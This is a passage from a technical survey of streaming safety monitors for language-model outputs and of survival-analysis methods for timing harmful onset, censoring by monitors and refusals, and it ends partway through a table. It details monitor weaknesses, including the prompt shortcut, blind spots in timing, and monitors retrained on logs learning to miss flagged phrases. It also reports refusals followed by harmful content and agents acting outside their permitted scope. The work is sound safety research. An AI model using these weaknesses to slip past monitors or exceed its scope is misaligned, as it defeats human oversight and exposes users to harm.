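HaloGuard 2.0 has 0.8 billion parameters and reaches an average F1 of 83.6 on six English benchmarks, compared with 81.0 for the best version of Qwen3Guard-Stream. Lenin and colleagues chose its thresholds on the same benchmarks, but the score was still 83.3 when they chose them on half of the data and tested on the other half. A bigger concern is that they also used the monitor's errors on these benchmarks to design its second round of training data. They kept copies of the test items out of that data, but the comparison still favors HaloGuard. Across the six benchmarks, HaloGuard stopped 14.3 percent of safe responses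 and missed 19.5 percent of harmful ones.

These F1 scores give almost no information about timing because, as in the *NExT-Guard* evaluation, a response counts as flagged if the monitor fires at any token. In the 200-token example, an alarm at token 1, 50 or 200 would count as a success.

### Finding the transition without onset labels

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that Anthropic built without labels for where harmful content begins. The monitor combines a classifier for requests with another that scores the response as the model writes it. Anthropic generated the training data from a "constitution", a written account of what is allowed and forbidden. The response classifier learns to predict the full response's label from each prefix, and stops the response when its score crosses a threshold.

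*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor system that addresses a weakness of response-level labels. In the paper's example, two responses share a harmless opening, but only one later turns harmful. Training on these labels pushes the score toward 0.5 throughout the opening. That score is a reasonable forecast of how the response will end, since half of these openings lead to harm, but it is wrong as an estimate of whether harm has begun. A monitor that acted on it would cut off harmless text.

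They change the loss so that the tokens with the highest scores count most. Each token's weight is proportional to exp(z/τ), where z is the token's score before it is converted to a probability and τ sets how strongly the weights favor high scores. With τ = 1, the value they use, a token with z = 2 counts about 148 times as much as one with z = −3. The monitor can therefore give the harmless opening of a harmful response a low score with almost no increase in the loss, as long as it gives a high score somewhere in that response. A single stretch of high scores in a safe response increases the loss greatly, which matches how the monitor is used, since one alarm ends the response.

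The scores are also averaged over 16 tokens during training, and deployment uses a running average instead. This prevents one odd token from triggering an alarm, but it can miss very short answers, which is why Lenin and colleagues avoid this kind of rule. The tradeoff seems sensible for Anthropic's system, which targets detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, because such help rarely fits in a few words.

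The monitor is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the internal activations of the model it protects. It needs almost no extra computation because the model computes those activations anyway. If the probe's score crosses a threshold, the system runs a larger classifier and combines the two scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because each one only triggers this second check.

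Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the larger classifier, and the full system would have refused 0.05 percent, compared with 0.38 percent for the original system. Hired testers attacked the system for about 1,700 hours, and none found a method that extracted detailed answers to all eight target questions. These results are strong evidence that the system resists attack while rarely disturbing ordinary users, but they don't show how soon it stops a response after harmful content begins, because the tests on stored attacks counted an alarm at any point as a successful defense.

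Li, Wu and colleagues train Kelp without onset labels, relying instead on the fact that harmful responses usually start safe and turn harmful later. Kelp learns to score the first ten tokens of every response as safe and the last ten according to the response's label. For the tokens in between, the loss penalizes frequent changes and any fall in the harm score. In the 200-token example, only tokens 1 to 10 and 191 to 200 have labels, and the score can rise anywhere among the other 180.

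Kelp's penalties don't determine where the score rises. A score that climbs steadily from low to high changes by the same total amount whether it climbs at token 50 or token 150, so the penalty is the same. Kelp therefore has to learn the position from patterns that recur across many responses. The first-ten rule also mislabels responses that are harmful from the start, which are probably common, judging by other datasets.

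To follow the response over time, Kelp keeps a recurrent risk state, a short list of numbers that it updates at every token:

new state = (1 − z) × old state + z × candidate

The candidate combines the protected model's activations at the current token with part of the old state. The gate z lies between 0 and 1, and Kelp learns to set it high when the new evidence is strong. An extrapolation step then pushes the state slightly further in the direction it is already moving.

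Kelp's recurrent state and new loss only work well together. On responses to WildGuard prompts, a simple baseline had an F1 of 50 when any flagged token counted as an alarm. Adding only the recurrent state gave 51 and adding only the new loss gave 41, but adding both gave 83. With only the recurrent state, Kelp scored 84 if it judged each response at its last token, so it could recognize harmful responses once they were complete but raised too many false alarms before then. The gain from adding both was much smaller on another set of prompts, where the baseline scored 78 and the full system 92.

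A more recent monitor, *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026), estimates the onset from its own scores. Training starts with every token carrying the response's label. After each pass through the training data, the method finds every rise in the monitor's score within a harmful response, and divides each rise by their total to get the probability that the onset was there. Suppose the score rose only at tokens 20, 50 and 120, by 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1. The onset probabilities would be 12.5, 75 and 12.5 percent. Each token's new target is the running sum of these probabilities: 0 before token 20, then 0.125, then 0.875 from token 50, and 1 from token 120. Over five passes, these targets gradually replace the original labels.

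The new targets bring a per-token classifier close to survival analysis, because each one sums an estimated distribution of the onset over the tokens so far. Each target is still the chance that harm has begun, and it applies only to responses already known to be harmful. In a test on 1,000 responses, the new targets reduced false alarms from 137 to 38 but increased missed harmful responses from 10 to 31.

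The method could also reinforce its own mistakes. If the score jumps at the first token because the request looks dangerous, the next target will place the onset there too. An F1 score that doesn't depend on which token triggers the alarm would not reveal this error. Wei and colleagues compared ADTGuard with four dedicated safety models they had adapted to the same data, including Qwen3Guard-Stream and SentGuard, which can check responses sentence by sentence. ADTGuard had the highest streaming F1 on four of five datasets.

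### The prompt shortcut

A monitor trained on the first HaloGuard corpus can do well by judging only the request, because almost every harmful response in that corpus is harmful from its first token. Lenin and colleagues call this the prompt shortcut.

The test used 332 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answer the same request, but one turns harmful partway through and the other stays safe. A monitor handles a pair correctly if it flags only the harmful response. The first-phase model did so for 13.9 percent of pairs. It flagged both responses in 45.8 percent and neither in 40.4 percent.

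The strongest evidence that the monitor relies mostly on the request is that it never flagged only the safe response in a pair. A monitor that read the responses badly would sometimes make that mistake, but one that relies mostly on the request would treat both responses alike because they share the same request.

On the harmful responses, the model's first alarm came a median of 40 tokens before the harmful content began. Without safe responses to the same requests for comparison, this would look like excellent forecasting. Any claim that a monitor anticipates harm therefore needs that comparison, including claims about hazard models. A hazard model may use the request, since dangerous requests do lead to more harm, but it can't tell from the request alone which of two responses will turn harmful or when.

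Training on more safe examples alone can reduce false alarms but also lower recall. In an early experiment, Lenin and colleagues relabeled 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding matching harmful ones. False alarms halved, but recall fell by 17 points because the model began to treat whole topics as safe. They then trained a copy of the first-phase model on matched pairs of safe and harmful responses and averaged its weights with the original's. The average F1 rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false alarms fell by 38 percent.

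The averaging gives up some of the improvement in timing. In an earlier round, the averaged model had an F1 of 81.0 and an onset recall (detection of harm that begins mid-response) of 47.6 percent. The model trained on pairs without averaging had a lower F1, 76.3, but an onset recall of 72.6 percent. Choosing a monitor by F1 would therefore favor the model that is worse at catching harm that begins mid-response. However, the test pairs came from the same process as the new training data, which probably exaggerates the gain in onset recall.

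### A forecast from the first token

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) built *ForeSight* to predict whether a response will be harmful as soon as the model has written one token. They had three judge models label each finished response and kept only the responses on which all three agreed. They then trained a classifier to predict the label from the numbers the model computes internally (its hidden state) just after the first token. The classifier selects the most informative numbers in each layer, groups the ones that behave alike, and averages each group.

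This target doesn't include position, so ForeSight estimates the total risk at the start and can't determine when to stop. A hazard model could still use its score to separate high-risk responses from low-risk ones before any harm appears.

ForeSight had the best F1 in nine of ten comparisons, covering five benchmarks and two models. The comparisons included safety models that were given the request and the first ten tokens of the response. With Llama 3.1 8B, ForeSight's F1 ranged from 64 to 79. Accuracy was lower when the classifier used the hidden state from just before the first token, which suggests that the first token adds information beyond the request.

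The results for the other model, Qwen3-8B, are much less certain because it rarely gave harmful answers. On the benchmark HarmEval, ForeSight would get its reported F1 of 83 and accuracy of 98.9 percent if only one of 94 responses were harmful and it caught that one but raised one false alarm. ForeSight's performance also varied when Wang and colleagues trained it on one benchmark and tested it on the other four. The average F1 ranged from 42 to 72, depending on the training benchmark and the model.

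## Which responses are censored, and what does that do to the estimates?

If a monitor stops a response at token 150, before any harmful content appears, we can't know whether it would have turned harmful later. The same is true of a response that reaches the token cap. Both are right-censored, meaning that the onset of harm, if there is one, comes after the last observed token. Hazards estimated from such data are reliable only if the censored responses were as likely to turn harmful as those that continued. That assumption is usually safe for a cap but rarely for a monitor.

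### How responses enter and leave observation

Service logs often record why a response ended. Anthropic's developer guide *Stop reasons and fallback* lists the reasons the company's interface reports. For a response that is harmless up to its last token, these reasons translate into survival terms as follows.

| Why the text stopped | Recorded reason | Status of the onset |
|---|---|---|
| The model finished | end_turn | Not censored, since no text follows |
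| The response hit the developer's token limit | max_tokens | Right-censored |
| The response filled the model's context window | model_context_window_exceeded | Right-censored |
| A safety classifier intervened | refusal | Right-censored for a reason tied to risk |
| The model is waiting for a tool | tool_use or pause_turn | The answer continues in a later record |

According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, models since Claude 4 return the "refusal" label when a streaming classifier intervenes, which can happen partway through an answer. A refusal that the model writes itself presumably ends with end_turn, like any other finished answer, so an analyst could easily misread the label as covering both. An answer with tool calls can span several records, and an analyst who treats each record as a separate response will restart the clock in the middle of the answer.

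A response that ends naturally without harm is not censored, because there is nothing left to observe. Treating it as censored would assume that it could still have turned harmful at the same rate as the responses still running. Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024), in *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, give a medical example of this mistake. In a study of relapse after stem cell transplants, treating patients who died as censored gave a five-year relapse probability of 51.5 percent. Accounting for the fact that they could no longer relapse gave 31.6 percent.

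Harmful responses can also be interval-censored, as with the sentence labels discussed earlier. Suppose a response passes the sentence-end check in *SentGuard* (2026) at token 40 and fails it at token 60. If both verdicts are right, the onset lies from token 41 to token 60. A response-level label widens the interval to the entire response. TRACE learns from such labels, and Garg and colleagues caution that the token at which its risk score crosses the threshold may not be where the harm begins.

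Intervals that wide can make even the hazards for 100-token blocks impossible to estimate without further assumptions. If the 100 harmful responses in the life table all ran past token 100 and had only response-level labels, the hazard in the first block could be anything from 0 to 10 percent.

Some responses enter observation late, such as the rollouts that Kavumba and colleagues use. Rollouts that continue a harmless 100-token prefix provide information about onset only from token 101 onward, so they should join the at-risk set at that token. Adding 600 such rollouts to the 1,000 responses in the life table and counting them from token 1 would lower the estimated hazard in the first block from 4 percent to 2.5 percent.

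Alligon and colleagues illustrate this bias, known as left truncation, with a study that found Academy Award winners lived almost four years longer than less successful actors. But winners had to live long enough to win, while the others could die at any age. A reanalysis found no significant difference.

Adding late entrants at the right token isn't always enough, because the correction assumes that the time of entry is unrelated to the time of the event, as *Estimating survival parameters under conditionally independent left truncation* explains. A researcher who cuts prefixes just before a passage that looks dangerous breaks this assumption. The rollouts then enter the at-risk set just as their risk is highest, which inflates the hazard at those tokens.

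### What a token cap hides

A cap that is the same for every response doesn't bias the hazard estimates below it, because every response is observed until it ends or reaches the cap. Jiang and colleagues treat mathematics answers that are unfinished at their limit of 4,096 tokens as censored, and make no predictions beyond that limit. Li and colleagues, who measure time in turns, likewise treat a conversation with no failure by the last follow-up as censored.

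Discarding the censored cases biases the estimates. Alligon and colleagues simulated 1,000 event times with a true median of 25, about 31 percent of them censored. The estimated median was 22.1 when they dropped the censored cases and 25.1 when they used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which keeps those cases in the at-risk set.

Developers choose the caps on response length, so caps often differ between applications. Suppose a customer-service chatbot has a cap of 500 tokens and a coding assistant has a cap of 20,000. After token 500, the at-risk set contains only coding answers, so a pooled hazard curve describes both products up to that point and only the coding assistant after it. Estimating a separate hazard for each application avoids this mixing, but no method can recover the chatbot's hazard at token 600 from responses that all stopped by token 500.

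The eventual harm rate is also uncertain whenever responses reach the cap. In the life table, 100 of the 1,000 responses turned harmful and 150 reached the cap while still harmless. The eventual rate is therefore between 10 percent, if none of the 150 would have turned harmful later, and 25 percent, if all of them would have. These bounds require no assumptions, and the gap between them always equals the censored share. If the capped responses carry the same 10 percent eventual risk as responses at the start of each block, the estimate is 11.5 percent, but the data can't confirm that assumption. Raising the cap is more informative. If only 20 responses were still running and harmless at a cap of 600, the gap would shrink from 15 percentage points to 2.

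### Why monitors bias the hazard

Standard survival methods assume independent censoring. Jackson, White and colleagues (2014), in *Relaxing the independent censoring assumption in the Cox proportional hazards model*, define this in terms of hazards. Write C for the token at which observation stops and X for the information that the analysis takes into account, such as the type of request. The assumption is

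h(t given X) = h(t given X and C > t)

The responses still under observation at token t must have the same hazard as the full group would have had if no response had been cut off. This condition is slightly weaker than complete independence between the onset time and the censoring time. It also depends on which covariates X includes, so censoring can be independent in an analysis that includes the type of request but informative in one that ignores it.

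A good monitor violates the assumption because it stops the riskiest responses. In the earlier example, 300 responses are at risk at token 201. Over the next 100 tokens, 60 of them have a 40 percent hazard and 240 have a 2.5 percent hazard, so without a monitor we expect 30 onsets, a hazard of 10 percent. If a monitor stops 50 of the 60 high-risk responses at token 200, we expect 10 onsets among the other 250 responses, 4 from the remaining high-risk responses and 6 from the low-risk ones.

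An analyst who treats the 50 stops as independent censoring would estimate a hazard of 10 in 250, or 4 percent. That is the correct rate for responses the monitor lets through, but it badly underestimates the model's own risk. A company that relied on it might conclude that the monitor was unnecessary, but switching it off would bring back all 30 onsets.

A per-token classifier is meant to fire after harm has begun, so many of the responses it stops already contain an onset and count as events. Someone should label the text up to the stop before classifying any stopped response as censored. Only false alarms and stops made in anticipation of harm leave the onset unknown, so only those responses are right-censored.

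We can't tell from the log alone whether the remaining stops were informative. The log would look the same whether all 50 stopped responses were about to turn harmful or none were. *Censoring in Clinical Trials* notes that, in general, the distribution of survival times is not identifiable without independent censoring, meaning that very different distributions can fit the same data.

The bias can get worse when developers train a new monitor on logs from an old one. *Learning (Predictive) Risk Scores in the Presence of Censoring due to Interventions* (Dyagilev and Saria, 2015) describes the same problem in hospitals. If doctors always treat patients with certain symptoms in time, those patients never have the adverse event, and a model trained on their records gives those symptoms a low risk score. Doctors elsewhere who trust the score may then leave such patients untreated. Similarly, if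 the old monitor always stopped responses at the words "mix the following chemicals", its logs would contain no harm after that phrase, and the new monitor could learn to let the phrase through.

Dyagilev and Saria's method learns from clinicians' judgments about which of two moments shows more severe disease, rather than using outcomes as labels. Judges could compare pairs of prefixes in the same way, and their answers would depend less on what an earlier monitor had stopped. But this would only rank the prefixes, without showing whether the hazard is 1 percent or 10 percent.

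### Correcting for stopped responses

One remedy is inverse-probability weighting, which weights the responses that continued so that they also represent similar ones that were stopped. In the example, only 10 of the 60 high-risk responses continued, a probability of 1 in 6, so each of those 10 gets a weight of 6. Their 4 expected onsets then count as 24. Adding the 6 from the low-risk group gives 30 onsets among 300 responses, which is the correct hazard of 10 percent.

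The correction makes the estimate less precise, because a few responses receive most of the total weight. Even if the weights are known exactly, the standard error in this example is about 3.2 percentage points, compared with 1.5 if all 300 responses had continued.

In *Mitigating selection bias in organ allocation models*, Schnellinger, Cantu and colleagues (2021) applied this method to the US system for allocating donor lungs, which ranks patients partly by how long they are likely to survive without a transplant. Patients leave the waiting list when they receive a transplant, so nobody observes how long they would have lived without one. The researchers reweighted the data to account for this and measured accuracy by AUC, which is roughly the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a patient who dies within a year than to one who survives. For patients on the waiting list, AUC rose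 from 0.66 to 0.73 in the data used to build the model and from 0.69 to 0.75 in later data, though the second gain could be due to chance (p = 0.083).

The weights must use the information that drove the censoring. *Revising model for end-stage liver disease from calendar-time cross-sections* describes a liver waiting list where new blood results affect both a patient's risk of death and the chance of a transplant, so a model that adjusts only for older results violates independent censoring. A hazard model that adjusts only for the user's request has the same problem, because a streaming monitor responds to text generated after the request. The natural solution is to save the monitor's score at every token and calculate the weights from those scores.

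Weighting fails if some kinds of response have no chance of continuing. Many monitors stop every response whose score crosses a threshold. If the monitor had stopped all 60 high-risk responses, none would be left to reweight. Schnellinger and colleagues had a related problem with patients who had almost no chance of a transplant, and removed them from the analysis. Doing the same with a monitor would remove the high-risk responses, which matter most.

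Developers can solve this by letting a random fraction of stopped responses continue offline, where no user sees the text. If the monitor stops all 60 responses and the developers continue 12 at random, each of the 12 gets a weight of 5. The 12 are expected to include 4.8 onsets, which again count as 24 after weighting. The developers know the weights exactly because they set the probability of continuing each response.

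This remedy works better for text than for medicine because a developer can restore the prefix and let the same model continue with the same settings, whereas a doctor can't undo a transplant to see what would have happened. The continuation is then a random draw from what the model would have written. If there are few stops, it may be simplest to continue every stopped response and skip the weights. Most of the work is computation and labeling. The method is less suitable for AI agents, because continuing a response may involve sending an email or changing a file.

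When nobody can continue the stopped responses, the analyst can still test how much the conclusion depends on them. Jackson and colleagues multiply the hazard after censoring by a chosen factor, where a factor of 1 corresponds to independent censoring. They then fill in the missing event times at random using the adjusted hazard. They repeat this several times, refit the model to each completed dataset and combine the results.

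The method has been applied to an HIV-prevention trial of 821 women in Tanzania. The trial recorded only 55 infections, but the analysis censored 165 women when they became pregnant. Unprotected sex can lead to both pregnancy and infection, so these women may well have been at higher risk than the women who remained.

The same approach gives a range of answers for the 50 stopped responses. The other 250 have an expected hazard of 4 percent.

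| Assumed hazard of the stopped responses | Onsets among the 50 | Hazard for all 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (same as the others) | 2 | 4% |
| 20% (5 times as high) | 10 | 6.7% |
| 40% (10 times as high) | 20 | 10% |
| 100% (all turn harmful) | 50 | 20% |

The data can't determine which row is right. In this example the third row is right, but an analyst might dismiss its factor of ten as extreme. Continuing even a small random sample of the stopped responses would show which factors are plausible.

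### A lower bound on the time to an unsafe response

The most rigorous treatment of censoring in AI safety so far is Davidov and colleagues' work on time to unsafe sampling, presented at AISTATS 2026. They measure time as the number of responses sampled for a prompt. Most prompts are censored, because sampling any realistic number of responses ends before an unsafe one appears. If a prompt produces an unsafe response once in a million attempts, ten attempts have a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding one.

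Davidov and colleagues therefore estimate a lower bound for each prompt instead of the time itself. A bound of 106 means that the first unsafe response should come no earlier than the 106th. They aim for 90 percent coverage, meaning the bound should hold for 90 percent of new prompts.

They start by generating 500 responses to each training prompt and fitting a model that predicts the probability of an unsafe response, p, from the prompt. If responses are independent, p determines the bound:

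bound = log(1 − τ) / log(1 − p), rounded up

Here τ is the accepted chance that an unsafe response comes before the bound. If p is 0.001 and τ is 0.1, the bound is 106. But the predicted p may be wrong, which would make the bound wrong too.

To correct for this, they use conformal prediction, a family of methods that adjust a model's predictions on held-out data until they are right as often as intended. The calibration works as follows:

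1. For each held-out prompt, choose a number of responses large enough to test the bounds of interest, up to a maximum M.
2. Decide at random whether to test the prompt at all. A prompt with probability π of being tested gets a weight of 1/π.
3. Generate responses to each selected prompt until one is unsafe or the chosen number is reached.
4. For each candidate τ, add up the weights of the prompts whose unsafe response came before the bound, and divide by the number of held-out prompts. This estimates how often the bound fails.
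5. Use the largest τ for which the estimated failure rate, at that value and all smaller ones, is at most 10 percent.

Suppose 1,000 held-out prompts each have a 25 percent chance of being tested, so each tested prompt has a weight of 4. If the bound fails for 20 of those tested, the estimated failure rate is 20 × 4 / 1,000, or 8 percent, which is acceptable.

The budget for a prompt may depend on the prompt but not on the responses. If the researchers stopped sampling early on prompts whose first responses looked safe, the censoring would no longer be independent. They choose the probability of testing each prompt to minimize the average weight for a given total budget. Unless a prompt is certain to be tested, its probability is proportional to one over the square root of the number of responses it needs, so a prompt that needs 400 responses is half as likely to be tested as one that needs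 100.

The method comes with a guarantee for finite samples. If n is the number of held-out prompts and γ is the largest possible weight, then with probability 1 − δ,

coverage ≥ 0.90 − √((2γ² + 5) / n × ln(1/δ))

The guarantee holds even if the prediction model is poor or the responses to a prompt depend on one another. However, limiting γ also limits the bounds, because M can be at most γ times the average budget per prompt. With γ = 2 and an average budget of 100 responses, no bound can exceed 200.

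Davidov and colleagues first tested the method on 100,000 synthetic prompts with known risks. For 90 percent of the prompts, the chance of an unsafe response was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. For the rest, it was between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000. The optimized method's coverage stayed close to the 90 percent target at every budget and varied least between runs. The uncalibrated model missed the target. A simpler calibration method, which set budgets regardless of the prompt, had coverage far below 90 percent at small budgets and above it at large ones.

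The next experiment used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 99,442 sentences, each split in half. Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, generated about 30 million completions of the first halves, and the classifier Detoxify labeled which were toxic. The optimized method again had coverage near 90 percent at every budget, and its bounds rose as the budget grew. The uncalibrated bounds were too conservative this time, and the simpler calibration gave invalid bounds at small budgets.

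With about 19,900 held-out prompts and γ = 2, the formula guarantees coverage of only about 86 percent at 95 percent confidence, so the method's coverage in practice was better than guaranteed. Censoring also affected the evaluation, because the researchers generated at most 2,400 responses per test prompt. The bounds from the two comparison methods sometimes exceeded that limit, so the researchers could only give a range for those methods' coverage. The optimized bounds stayed within the limit, so the researchers could measure their coverage directly.

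The 90 percent coverage applies to prompts as a whole, so it could still hold if the bound failed for every prompt in the most dangerous tenth and held for all others. Davidov and colleagues warn against selecting prompts with especially high or low bounds and expecting 90 percent coverage among them. The guarantee also assumes that future prompts resemble the calibration prompts. Because Detoxify supplied the labels, the bounds predict when Detoxify will flag a response, which may differ from when a person would.

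### What does not carry over to tokens

The calibration could work with token caps that researchers draw at random before generation, but not with stops by a monitor that reads the text. According to *History-Aware Conformal Prediction Sets for Censored Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2026), early conformal methods for survival data required a known censoring time for every subject, including those who had the event first. A token cap meets this requirement. A monitor may not meet it, because if generation ends soon after the onset, nobody knows when the monitor would have stopped the response. Later methods need only the event time or the censoring time, whichever is earlier, but a monitor's stops would still depend on risk.

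Responses that end safely are a bigger obstacle. A tester can keep sampling responses to a prompt until an unsafe one appears, but most responses finish without turning harmful. In the life table, 900 of the 1,000 responses have no onset by token 300. A lower bound of 300 tokens for every response would therefore have 90 percent coverage but be useless to a monitor. A bound with 99 percent coverage would be more informative. It would fall at about token 26 if the onsets in the first block are spread evenly, but estimating it reliably would take far more data because it depends on the 1 percent of responses with the earliest onsets.

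Measuring time in tokens also requires knowing where the harmful content begins, whereas Davidov and colleagues needed only to know whether each response was safe or unsafe. If the labels identify only the first harmful sentence, treating its first token as the onset keeps the lower bound valid but makes it more conservative. The formula that converts p into a bound would also have to change, since it assumes a constant hazard.

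Finally, their bound depends only on the prompt, so it doesn't change as the response develops. It could help a service decide which prompts need closer monitoring, but a decision to stop the response at token 200 should also depend on the first 200 tokens.

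## How do competing-risks methods treat refusals and safe endings?

A response that ends while still harmless can no longer turn harmful. Competing-risks methods give each way of leaving the at-risk set its own hazard, then calculate the chance of harm from all the hazards together. This suits safe endings, but it suits refusals only when the response ends with the refusal, because a model may write that it can't help and then help anyway.

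### Two answers from one life table

Let T now stand for the token at which a response either turns harmful or ends safely, whichever comes first, and let J record which of the two it was. The cause-specific hazard of event k is

h_k(t) = P(T = t and J = k given T ≥ t)

In the life table of 1,000 responses, the cause-specific hazards of harm are the 4, 5 and 10 percent already given. Those of a safe ending are 36, 45 and 40 percent. The cumulative incidence of harm takes each block's harm hazard, multiplies it by the share of responses still harmless and running when the block starts, and adds up the results:

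1 × 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.10

This matches the 100 onsets in the table. An analyst who treats safe endings as censored gets 17.9 percent (1 − 0.96 × 0.95 × 0.90).

Both calculations use the same harm hazards. Analysts can correctly estimate these hazards by removing finished responses from the at-risk set, which standard software does if those responses are coded as censored, as Austin, Lee and Fine (2016) explain in *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data*. The analyst goes wrong later by multiplying the harmless shares as if only harm could end a response.

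*A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes the risk without elimination of competing events from the risk under their elimination. The first is the share of responses that will turn harmful by token 300, which is 10 percent. The second, the higher figure, is the share that would turn harmful by token 300 if no response could end before then. A service rarely needs the second figure, but a developer might want it before changing a model's settings to force longer answers.

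Even for that purpose, 17.9 percent is right only if the finished responses would have been as risky as the ones that continued. In the earlier example, 600 responses had no risk and 400 had a 10 percent hazard in every block. The pooled hazards were 4, 5 and 9 percent, so multiplying the harmless shares and subtracting from 1 gives a risk of 17.0 percent. If every response had to run to token 300, about 108 of the 400 risky ones would turn harmful, or 10.8 percent of all 1,000.

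The hazard of a safe ending affects the number of incidents as much as the hazard of harm does. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, gives a formula for constant hazards. Bouke measures time in an AI agent's attempts at a task, each of which can end in approved completion, a safe stop or an action outside the agent's permitted scope. With unlimited attempts, the chance that the agent eventually acts outside its scope is the hazard of that ending divided by the sum of all three hazards.

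The same formula works for tokens. If the hazard per token is 0.1 percent for harm and 0.9 percent for safe endings, 10 percent of responses eventually turn harmful. A wordier model with the same hazard of harm but half the hazard of a safe ending, 0.45 percent, would reach 18 percent. Bouke also derives the largest token cap that keeps the risk within a chosen limit. For the first model, a 5 percent limit would require a cap of 68 tokens, while a 10 percent limit would require no cap.

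### The Fine–Gray model

Incidence depends on every hazard, so an intervention can lower the incidence of harm without changing the hazard of harm. Suppose new training makes early refusals more common, so that 66 percent of responses end safely in the first block instead of 36 percent, and all the other hazards stay the same. The incidence of harm by token 300 falls from 10 to 7 percent, but a regression on the cause-specific hazard of harm would show no effect.

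Austin and colleagues found this pattern in patients hospitalized with heart failure. Cancer had almost no association with the rate of cardiac death among patients still alive (a hazard ratio of 0.96), but it lowered the incidence of cardiac death (a ratio of 0.82), presumably because many patients with cancer died of something else first.

The second ratio comes from the Fine–Gray model, which describes incidence directly. It uses a quantity called the subdistribution hazard, which keeps responses that have ended safely in the at-risk set:

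| Tokens | Onsets | Still harmless and running | Same, plus safely ended | Cause-specific hazard | Subdistribution hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 40 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4% | 4% |
| 101–200 | 30 | 600 | 960 | 5% | 3.1% |
| 201–300 | 30 | 300 | 930 | 10% | 3.2% |

Finished responses can no longer turn harmful, but counting them as at risk makes the harmless shares multiply to the overall harmless share. The three shares, 960/1,000, 930/960 and 900/930, multiply to 0.90, so the incidence is 10 percent. Putter, Schumacher and van Houwelingen (2020), in *On the relation between the cause‐specific hazard and the subdistribution rate*, call the ratio of the two at-risk sets the reduction factor. It falls from 1 to 0.63 to 0.32 in the table, and multiplying it by the cause-specific hazard gives the subdistribution hazard.

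For a response with features x, such as the type of request, the model is

F(t given x) = 1 − exp(−Λ(t) × exp(βx))

Here F is the cumulative incidence of harm and Λ(t) is a baseline estimated from the data. A positive β always means a higher incidence, but a positive coefficient in a cause-specific model may not, because the same feature may also make responses end sooner.

The Fine–Gray model is better for forecasts made before a response begins, such as which prompts will produce the most incidents. Cause-specific hazards are better for studying what makes harm begin and for live monitoring. Putter and colleagues write that the subdistribution hazard is of no use for predictions that update over time, because its at-risk set includes cases that have already ended. If a monitored response is still running at token 200, the relevant hazard for the next block is the cause-specific one, 10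 percent. The subdistribution hazard is only 3.2 percent because it still counts 630 finished responses as at risk.

Unless it accounts for token caps, a Fine–Gray analysis would keep a refusal that ended at token 60 in the extended at-risk set forever, even past the point where its cap would have stopped it. *The Ghosh-Lin and Fine-Gray models* (2026) handles limits known in advance by removing cases from the set when they reach their limit, and uses weights only for censoring that happens at random. This would help a company that pools logs from products with different caps.

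Neither kind of hazard can safely support a claim that one version of a model caused less harm than another. Young and colleagues point out that the cases still at risk may differ between the groups because of what happened earlier. If a new version refuses most dangerous requests at once, its responses still running at token 200 are a different mix from the old version's. Comparing the two versions' cumulative incidences by token 300 avoids this problem if the service assigns requests to them at random.

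### Rival endings and rival harms

At each token, a harmless response can turn harmful, end or continue. Piller and colleagues describe a standard model for such data, the multinomial logit, which gives each event a score η and converts the scores to hazards:

h_harm = exp(η_harm) / (1 + exp(η_harm) + exp(η_end))

The hazard of ending has the same denominator as the hazard of harmful onset, so the two can never add up to more than 1. This matters near a natural stopping point, where the hazard of ending at a single token can be close to 1. The shared denominator also means that the two hazards must be estimated jointly. *Discrete-time Competing-Risks Regression with or without Penalization* (2023) notes that the likelihood splits into a separate piece for each event in continuous time but not in discrete time.

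A language model's hazard of ending its response can be calculated directly, unlike the hazards of competing events in medicine. The model ends its response by producing a special end marker, and it calculates a probability for that marker at every step. After adjustment for the sampling settings, this probability is the hazard of ending, given the prefix, so only the hazard of harm has to be learned from labeled data.

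The same methods can separate types of harm. If 45 of the 100 onsets in the life table are abuse and 55 are hacking instructions, the cumulative incidences are 4.5 and 5.5 percent, which add up to the total. *Wild Bootstrap for Counting Process-Based Statistics* (2023) notes that when each type has its own Fine–Gray model, the predicted incidences can sum to more than 100 percent. For example, if two types have incidences of 40 and 50 percent and a feature doubles both subdistribution hazards, the predictions become 64 and 75 percent. Incidences calculated from cause-specific hazards can't total more than 100 percent.

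Types of harm are competing risks only if observation stops at the first one. A response that becomes abusive at token 40 can still give hacking instructions at token 200, unless a monitor cuts it off. To learn how often a model gives hacking instructions, an analyst should keep checking a response for them after it becomes abusive.

### Does a refusal end the risk?

*Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* (2025) treats text generation as a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities. It assumes that once a model has written a refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that," it either stops or keeps refusing. If so, a refusal would be a competing event from its first sentence, and an analyst could stop tracking the response at that point.

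If the onsets are right, at most 0.7 percent of responses in the first HaloGuard corpus refuse first and turn harmful later. Such a response has safe text before its onset, and only 3,122 unsafe responses in the corpus do. Lenin and colleagues label many more responses, 33,431 of 478,532 (7.0 percent), as "mixed", meaning partly refusing and partly complying, but the label doesn't record which part came first or whether the compliant part was harmful.

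*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, has a similar limitation. Across the models it tested, 17 percent of responses complied fully with the request and 4 percent complied partially, but partial compliance could mean either a refusal followed by help or a weaker version of what the user asked for.

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*. They fine-tuned the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 300 harmful coding examples. They then gave it 110 harmful requests and grouped these by how likely the model was to open with a refusal.

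| Initial refusal probability | Requests | Refusal followed by harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.6 | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| 0.6–0.9 | 68 | 52 (76%) |
| 0.9–1.0 | 32 | 22 (69%) |

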